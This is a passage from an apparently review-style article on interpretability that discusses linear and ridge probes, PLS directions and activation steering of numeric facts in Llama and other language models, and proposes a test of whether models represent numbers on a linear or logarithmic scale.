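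The direction itself is a bigger problem, because it comes from the probe that could have fitted any labels. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why such a probe can point in a direction that the model does not use. They divide the hidden states into principal components and show that a ridge probe gives each component the weight

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

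where n is the number of examples. If λ is zero, a component with very little variance can get a large weight even if its covariance with the target is accidental. A larger λ prevents this.

Suppose the first component of Cacioli's 26 hidden states has a correlation of 0.95 with log magnitude and 100 times the variance of each of the other 24 components. A probe that fits all 26 logarithms exactly would point 73° away from the first component. Most of a push along the probe's direction would therefore go into the other 24 components, even though the first component correlates with log magnitude strongly enough to pass Cacioli's check easily.

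Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the directions that probes find for birth year, with a sample of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They fitted the probes at layer 8, then replaced one person's position along a probe's direction with another's. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move to the second person's decade.

| Direction | R² for birth year | Typical error after the exchange |
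|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.93 | 3.7 decades |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.75 | 2.7 decades |
| Direction trained to change the output | 0.31 | 2.5 decades |

The unpenalised probe had the best R², but exchanging positions along its direction left the error the same as with no intervention. R² was measured on the examples used for fitting, where an unpenalised probe with 4,096 weights would score about 0.51 even on random labels. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its effect on the model's output, so the result does not show that every ridge probe would work.

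Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.1 with a similar number of examples, a penalty 100,000 times smaller. The two penalties are not strictly comparable, because the variance of hidden states differs between models and layers. Still, their probes may have behaved almost as if they had no penalty. This could explain why their scaled push failed. If a probe has large weights, a tiny push can change its output by the chosen amount, but it may be too small to affect the model.

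The problem also occurs with concepts other than numbers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that for concepts such as truthfulness, steering a model along a probe direction can change its behaviour much less than steering it along the direction between the average hidden states of two classes.

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) used a similar intervention for digit count, with a ridge probe that separated numbers below 10 from those of 10 or more. This probe was fit to only 17 numbers, so it has the same weakness.

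### Steering birth years and populations

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) steered Llama 2 models' answers to questions about numerical facts, such as people's birth years and places' populations and elevations. For each kind of fact, they fitted PLS to the hidden states for 1,000 people or places. They then pushed the hidden states for 100 others along the PLS directions, in 80 steps from strongly negative to strongly positive.

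Larger pushes along a PLS direction generally produced larger answers. In Llama 2 13B, the Spearman correlation between the push and the answer was 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevations and 0.65 for populations. PLS's accuracy in predicting a quantity was a poor guide to how well its direction steered the model. Steering worked better for elevations than for populations, although PLS predicted elevations with an R² of only 0.43 and populations with an R² of at least 0.79.

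The answers changed unevenly. When Heinzerling and Inui asked for Karl Popper's birth year, the unchanged model correctly answered 1902. Positive pushes along the first direction raised the answer to 1929, 1932 and 1941. Negative pushes lowered it to the 1880s and then to 1619, after which it rose to 1888.

The directions also affected answers about other quantities. Pushes along the birth-year direction changed the model's answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this effect is expected, because people born later usually die later. But in Llama 2 7B, the average correlation for unrelated quantities was 0.53, not far below the 0.65 for the intended ones. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use shared directions that separate small values from large ones.

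In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) applied the method to questions such as whether one person was born before another. They pushed the hidden state at the end of the second name along the first PLS direction and counted how often the answer switched between yes and no. For birth and death years in Llama 3 8B, this switched more answers than pushing along a random direction, but only in about the first half of the layers. The difference was smaller for latitudes, which the model compared with only 56% accuracy. Mistral and Qwen gave similar results for birth years.

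This measure counts any switch, even if the push should have made the original answer more certain. It therefore shows that the direction affects comparisons, but not that it moves the birth year the right way. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how far the year has moved.

Birth years cannot distinguish a linear scale from a logarithmic one, because their range is too narrow. Suppose a push changes 1900 to 1950. Repeating the push should give 2000 if it adds a constant, or 2001 if it multiplies by a constant. A one-year difference is undetectable if the model's answers jump by decades. The choice of year zero is also arbitrary, so the ratio of two years has no natural meaning. Latitudes can be negative, which rules out an ordinary logarithm.

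Populations cover a wide enough range. For the German town of Zittau, Llama 2 13B's answers ran from 12,000 to 7.5 billion.

| Strength of the push | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 million |
| 0.2 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 7.5 billion |

The first step of 0.1 multiplied the answer by 250 and the second by 130, but doubling the push from 0.5 to 1.0 had no effect. The strongest push in the other direction divided the answer by only 3.3. Equal steps did not change the answer by a constant amount or a constant factor. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the scale is monotonic but not linear, and suggest that the model tends to output numbers common in text, such as the populations of China and the world.

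The choice of direction may also have contributed. As with the groups around powers of ten, a PLS direction fitted to raw populations depends mainly on what distinguishes the largest places from the rest, so it may not capture the differences between a village and a town.

### Adding or multiplying

An intervention could distinguish a linear scale from a logarithmic one by shifting the hidden states of numbers of very different sizes by the same distance along the direction that encodes them. If the position of a number x along that direction is proportional to x, the shift should add the same amount to every number. If the position is proportional to log x, the shift should multiply every number by the same factor. The table shows both predictions for a shift that turns 100 into 200.

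| Starting number | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| 100, pushed twice | 300 | 400 |

The test could also measure scales between linear and logarithmic. If the position is proportional to x^β, a small push changes the number by an amount proportional to x^(1−β). A graph of log change against log x has a slope of 0 for a linear scale and close to 1 for a logarithmic one. Unlike the exponent that Cacioli fitted to distances, this slope would describe the scale that affects the model's output.

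The design that El-Shangiti and colleagues used could be adapted to test scale with yes-or-no questions comparing two numbers. If the scale is logarithmic, the push needed to make the model judge 20 larger than 30 should also make it judge 200 larger than 300. If the scale is linear, the second comparison would need a push ten times as large.

The direction should come from a method that does not assume a linear or a logarithmic scale. Researchers could compare the directions from well-regularised probes for x and log x with a direction trained to change the output over a narrow range, where the two scales almost agree. They would also have to check that the altered hidden states stay close to naturally occurring ones. If the numbers lie on a curve, moving a hidden state in a straight line can take it off the curve, as happened when Sarfati and colleagues steered the average of a list.

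The model's most likely answer is too coarse a measure because it can jump between round numbers. An average of all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, would change more smoothly. Emneby and colleagues calculated such an average with decades as the possible answers.

An intervention that increases different numbers by the same amount could be changing a digit rather than moving the numbers along a linear scale. For example, changing the tens digit from 7 to 9 adds 20 to both 578 and 5,678. To count as evidence for a linear scale, the same small intervention would have to increase numbers smoothly across boundaries such as 99 to 100, where several digits change at once.

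No published study appears to have run this test. Zhu and colleagues came close with their scaled push. Their probe predicts log₂ x, so adding 1 to its output should have doubled the answer. But the model's answers did not change, so the result is not evidence for either scale. Their stronger push did change the answers to problems whose correct sums ranged from 2,000 to almost 20,000. Plotting the size of each change against the original answer would give a first indication of whether that push adds or multiplies. Heinzerling and Inui leave open the related question of whether a push that changes a birth year by 100 years would change an elevation by 100 metres or by an amount that is similarly large for elevations.
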